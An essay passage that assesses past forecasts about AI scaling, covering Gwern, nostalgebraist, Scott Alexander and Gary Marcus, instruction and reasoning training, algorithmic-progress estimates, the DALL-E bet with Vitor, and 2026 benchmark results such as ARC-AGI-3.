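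The 2022 review contained a related mistake, which Gwern now calls his most important wrong prediction. He expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and its popularity panicked them into doing so. After reading Hoffmann and colleagues, he also predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest model of the ordinary kind that uses every parameter on every token. It is unclear whether he was right, because companies now rarely disclose sizes.

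In a rougher calculation, given in a footnote, Gwern estimated that predicting text as well as a person would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but called the extrapolation irresponsible. No one has come close to using that much compute, yet AI systems have proved major mathematical conjectures. Either the extrapolation was too pessimistic, or a model can surpass people at another task without matching them at predicting text.

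### What companies added besides size

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When asked a question, it might answer, or it might write five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this in a 2022 project called InstructGPT. First, people wrote good responses to a range of requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score, to train the model to produce answers the second network rated highly.

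Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The raters were judging helpfulness, and the small model did not know more than the large one. But a few months of human feedback could outweigh a hundredfold difference in size on helpfulness, the quality most users notice. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web page.

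Reasoning models came next. OpenAI released the first in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training one called R1. In training, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, writing out its steps, and a program checks the final answers. The training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. No one has to rate the steps, so training can use a huge number of problems.

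In one experiment, DeepSeek applied only this kind of training to an existing model. The model's score on the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70% with no change in the number of parameters. Size still seemed to matter, because a 32-billion-parameter model given the same training reached only 47%. The two starting models differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that reinforcement learning gets more out of a model that already knows more.

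Companies also gave models tools, such as web search and the ability to write and run programs. A model with these tools can solve the arithmetic problems in the GPT-3 paper by running one line of code instead of doing the calculation itself.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of the old recipe

The closest thing to a direct test of size is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and called its largest model yet. It had much more pretraining (the initial stage of learning to predict text) and the usual instruction training, but it was not a reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME it scored 37%, against 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini, which was much cheaper to use, scored 87%.

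More pretraining therefore still helped a lot, but the newer method helped far more on problems with checkable answers. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that GPT-4.5 looked underwhelming only because it lacked the full benefit of reinforcement learning. That seems fair, and if so, GPT-4.5 is evidence against relying on pretraining alone, not against large models.

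OpenAI's next major release followed the same logic. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because the company put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Grok 4 points the same way. It had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as the news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

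The move away from size was brief. In the same September 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 probably would not repeat the reduction in compute. If the Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4. In September 2026 it led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

### Dividing the credit

In 2024 remarks quoted on Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said that GPT-3 had changed what limited progress in the field. He recalled that around 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3, he said, better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity."

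Researchers usually estimate the gain from better methods by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho collected the published estimates, which range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction per year. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Compute has grown about fivefold a year, so better methods would be a larger factor than compute at his best guess, but a smaller one at the bottom of his range.

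Other recent estimates fall inside or near that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets central values of 4 to 8 times from Meta's LLaMA models, with margins of error running from 1 to 10. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the cost of reaching a given level falls after somebody first reaches it. Its median is 16 times, and the 60 in its title comes from weighting some levels more heavily than others.

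Epoch AI's essay acknowledges that these estimates are weak. In an earlier paper, Ho wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. None of the estimates fully includes instruction training or reinforcement learning, because companies publish too little about them. Models may also have improved more on benchmarks than on other work, in which case all the estimates are too high.

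*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes far more to compute, concluding that it explains 80–90% of the differences in performance among the leading models on a harder version of MMLU. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. Both findings can hold, because good methods let a company reach last year's level with less compute, while the highest score in any year has usually gone to a company that used more. But a single exam-style benchmark is a narrow basis for the 80–90% figure, and companies with the most compute also tend to have the best data and staff, so the effect of compute alone is hard to isolate.

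The division between size and better methods may not even be well defined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If a better method helps more at larger scale, part of its benefit depends on having more computing power. By the paper's estimate, 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers, and most of the rest came from the 2022 correction. GPT-3 was already a transformer, and the correction was about how to scale up, so "just much bigger" would also be a good description of the years that followed.

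That reading has two problems. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to models 100,000 times larger. They also left out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from better data, as companies moved from raw web pages to text that they filter, rewrite or generate for training. A forum reply in a related argument, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists a dozen or so changes to the design and training of recent open models, but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Ho thinks data and scale both matter but isn't sure that together they account for all of the gains.

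### Prompting or fine-tuning?

Nostalgebraist told his critics in 2020 that, as a tool for people, fine-tuning would "always be preferred" to few-shot prompting. This was wrong as a forecast of what users would do. Most users type a request to a language model and never train one. They seldom supply worked examples either, because models now follow plain instructions.

They can do so because companies fine-tune a model once, at great expense, and everyone prompts the result. Nostalgebraist had argued that a model like GPT-2 already contained a great deal of knowledge, and that fine-tuning drew it out better than putting examples in a prompt. InstructGPT supports this argument, since it beat a model a hundred times its size after training on a fairly small amount of human feedback. But he was thinking of a separate fine-tuned model for each job, as in his own work, and did not foresee that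 one round of fine-tuning could prepare a model for almost any request.

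## How later forecasts by Alexander and his critics have fared

In June 2022, two years after declining to take a side, Alexander made testable predictions on Astral Codex Ten, the blog he started after Slate Star Codex. He was writing about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew pictures from written descriptions but often mixed up which object had which property. Alexander expected somewhat better models to fix this within months. His chief opponent was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubted that neural networks like DALL-E 2 would ever reason reliably just by growing larger. Marcus wanted to combine them with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

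### Marcus's prompts, tried again

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. For example, it gave a total of five when the prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander tried prompts from both lists on the newest version of GPT-3. The new version got five to seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marked them, and 4.5 out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer with a stained suit. The new version's completion still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

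The test had only fifteen prompts, and Alexander graded it himself. He tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published examples. When the model gave doubtful answers about someone who grew up in Trenton and about some keys left in a pub, he reworded the questions until it did better. His total of five to seven doesn't depend on the new wordings.

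The choice of prompts was a more serious problem. Alexander retested only failures, so, as Davis pointed out, he could not have noticed anything that had got worse. These models also choose words partly at random, so the old GPT-3 would probably have passed a few of the same prompts on a second attempt. Davis went through the full 2020 list with the newer model and found a much smaller improvement, with some backsliding, according to Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*

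The test also could not show that size caused the improvement, as Alexander claimed in his full title, "AI Size Solves Flubs." He described the new model as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. That training may account for much of the gain.

Some of the prompts were poor tests of reasoning. The data-labeling company Surge AI gave five of them to people. Six out of 15 put the lawyer in the bathing suit, and about half continued the story about the keys so that the keys were no longer in the pub. Only two-thirds named the obvious language for someone who grew up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton. People who think they are finishing a story don't treat it as a logic problem, and a program trained to continue text may not either.

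Marcus accepted that the systems were now more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think they had acquired a model of the world. He argued that they had more data about how people use words, so their mistakes might take longer to find. He cared whether the general kinds of failure persisted, not whether a particular string of words still produced them. Davis had just asked the newer GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and it reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months.

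Alexander had already said that his results did not prove Marcus wrong. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, he questioned the idea that a mind either has a model of the world or lacks one. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He suggested that brains and artificial networks might both start with shallow patterns and build deeper ones as they grow, until some amount to logic. He was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true, and objected mainly to what he saw as Marcus's certainty that it was false. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had only ever described the failures as evidence and had not claimed they were proof.

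### Alexander's five forecasts

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to, and listed five forecasts of his own.

| Forecast | Alexander's probability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, someone releases a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Met |
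| 2. Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Leaning yes |
| 3. The first system that most people accept as AGI descends in some important way from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 90% | Leaning yes |
| 4. Forecast 3 holds, and AGI needs no paradigm shift centered on people adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Leaning yes, but disputed |
| 5. Forecast 3 holds, and AGI needs no further paradigm shift at all, beyond what lets a model handle more than short texts | 40% | Not yet decidable |

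Marcus more or less conceded the first forecast in September 2026, when he called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressive and noted that multiple reports described it as a genuine advance.

For the second, Alexander suggested that a model might have to beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. Today's models would very probably pass. By July 2025, a commenter on Alexander's blog had reported that models handled Marcus's old reasoning examples perfectly. "Few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter standard, and Marcus doesn't accept well-known examples as a test, since companies can train on them. He also complained that the term "deep-learning-based" was so vague that it excluded almost nothing.

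The other three forecasts cannot be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has claimed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which Marcus disputes. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI," according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In a 2022 exchange published by Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "general intelligence" is meaningless without a stated goal and environment, and that the future held only "better and better gadgets." If he is right, these three forecasts may never be clearly settled. Pinker also remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, though people now use its successors for all three.

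The third forecast still looks safe, because every system that anyone now proposes as AGI or nearly AGI comes from the same line of work as GPT-3. Whether the fifth holds depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length is a good candidate. But Alexander allowed AGI to differ from 2022 AI about as much as 2022 AI differed from 2015 AI, and researchers invented the transformer between those years. By that standard, a new stage of training for an existing design might not count.

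Marcus accepted Alexander's fourth and fifth forecasts as bets, without naming a stake. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needed symbols at 80%, and compared these with 60% and 34% for Alexander. The second comparison is slightly unfair because Alexander's fourth forecast also required the third to come true, so his 34% included the 10% chance that AGI would not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had joined in on Alexander's side, was struck that the two men's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. His observation is fair for paradigm shifts in general but less so for symbols.

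### Symbols by another route

Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write code and use other symbolic tools are evidence for his view. In September 2026 he made a stronger version of the argument about ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%.

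GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra used these notes to record the state of each puzzle in a dense private shorthand, listing the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of new environments it had seen. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after arguing for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade.

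He has a case, because in 2022 he wrote that a language model working as one part of a larger system, with a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements, would count as a paradigm shift. A file of notes comes close to that. The software around the model also matters a great deal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted by OpenAI.

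The answer to Marcus is that Alexander's fourth forecast excluded symbolic systems that people deliberately add. Engineers gave Astra somewhere to write, but it devised the shorthand itself. This fits Alexander's 2022 suggestion that logic could grow out of pattern-matching in a large enough network. A program that runs a model's code is more clearly a human addition, though using a calculator doesn't give a person a different kind of mind. Alexander is therefore ahead on the wording of the forecast. Marcus was right that symbols would be important, and his opponents' networks proved able to produce them.

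Scores have risen since. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

### The bet with Vitor

Alexander's optimism about DALL-E 2 also led to a bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that drawing a complicated scene correctly would require a real model of the world. Vitor reminded him of an earlier forecast about model size that no model had come close to meeting. By Vitor's account, Alexander had written in the comments on his 2020 GPT-3 post that models would have about 100 trillion parameters by 2022.

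They agreed on five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. DALL-E 2 got none of the five right. The best image program available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail for three of the five. The stake was $100, and Gwern would judge if they disagreed.

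Alexander declared that he had won that September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball player. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He conceded that one robot was only "sort of an attempt" at a farmer.

Marcus objected, and Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 242* that five examples could prove little. He still thought the pictures were "some evidence" that normal progress would be enough. Surge AI then asked ten people to check the pictures and reported that only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, because the supposed bell looked more like a globe, and nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and apologized to Vitor.

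Progress over the next year was slower than many people expected. Traders on a prediction market gave a 62% chance that Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, would find a winner among 2023's models. Chen's raters passed OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on only two prompts and Midjourney on none.

On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he and Vitor had agreed robots could stand in for people, but this did not affect the result because GPT-4o drew people. Vitor conceded the bet but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory and then retracted it, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted this and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

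The bet's terms allowed any method, so the result doesn't show that size alone was enough. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered this kind of drawing. The prompts had been public for three years, and companies could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander replied that GPT-4o succeeded on new prompts about as hard as the original five, and that he had already shown it failing on a harder one. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

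In the same July 2025 post, Alexander looked back at the 2020 debate and thought that events had gone against Marcus, who had concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches." Alexander wrote that his position had "always been" that real understanding is pattern-matching at sufficient depth. But in 2022 he had called the same idea roughly an even bet, and in June 2020 he had declined to judge between gwern and nostalgebraist. In the 2025 post he also acknowledged that people were still much better at a certain kind of "mental agency," and he considered this a large difference of degree.

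### Nostalgebraist's forecast

Nostalgebraist made his boldest prediction in July 2021, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal." They would automate routine language work, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it."

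He accepted most of the argument for scaling. He agreed that prediction error would keep falling, possibly to the limit set by the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities. He doubted only that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. If the important abilities depended on the last small reductions in error, reaching them might take an absurd amount of computing.

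Nostalgebraist's doubts came from reading tens of thousands of samples, many of them by his own Tumblr bot. Each larger model made sense for longer before it broke down, but then broke down just as badly. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make the same kind of mistake, only a little less often.

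The central forecast was wrong. Models that prove open conjectures and work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles are smart in ways that GPT-3 was not, and their reasoning has accomplished a great deal. He might answer that he was predicting the effect of model size, and that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. That is partly true, but in DeepSeek's experiments the same training improved a large model much more than a small one.

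Another part of the essay has held up better. Nostalgebraist argued that prompting "vastly" underestimates what a model can do, because a model trained to imitate text is not rewarded for its best work. He compared it to testing a mouse in a maze with no food at the end. He thought researchers should reward right answers and then see what the model could do. Companies later trained reasoning models in much this way, and scores rose sharply with no increase in model size. Such training may create abilities as well as reveal them, but the results suggest he had found a real flaw in how people were judging GPT-3.

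When he published the essay in November 2021, he wrote that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He also added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. On some tasks, ability appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, which he had thought almost never happened.

### Where the best models still fail

In his remarks on GPT-6 Astra, Marcus expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best results where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI has since published evidence on this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Its staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.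 On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

These are the faults of a weak colleague, and they are much less basic than GPT-3's suggestion that a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. They are also shrinking. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models had averaged 65% in the previous round, published three weeks earlier.

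Marcus restated his forecast in July 2025, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He said his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucination (confidently stating false things), and he thought this still held. He has a good case on reasoning, since the largest gains came after companies added reinforcement learning. But he had thought the missing piece was most likely symbolic machinery, which reinforcement learning is not. His claim is also hard to disprove now, because no leading company relies on scaling alone.
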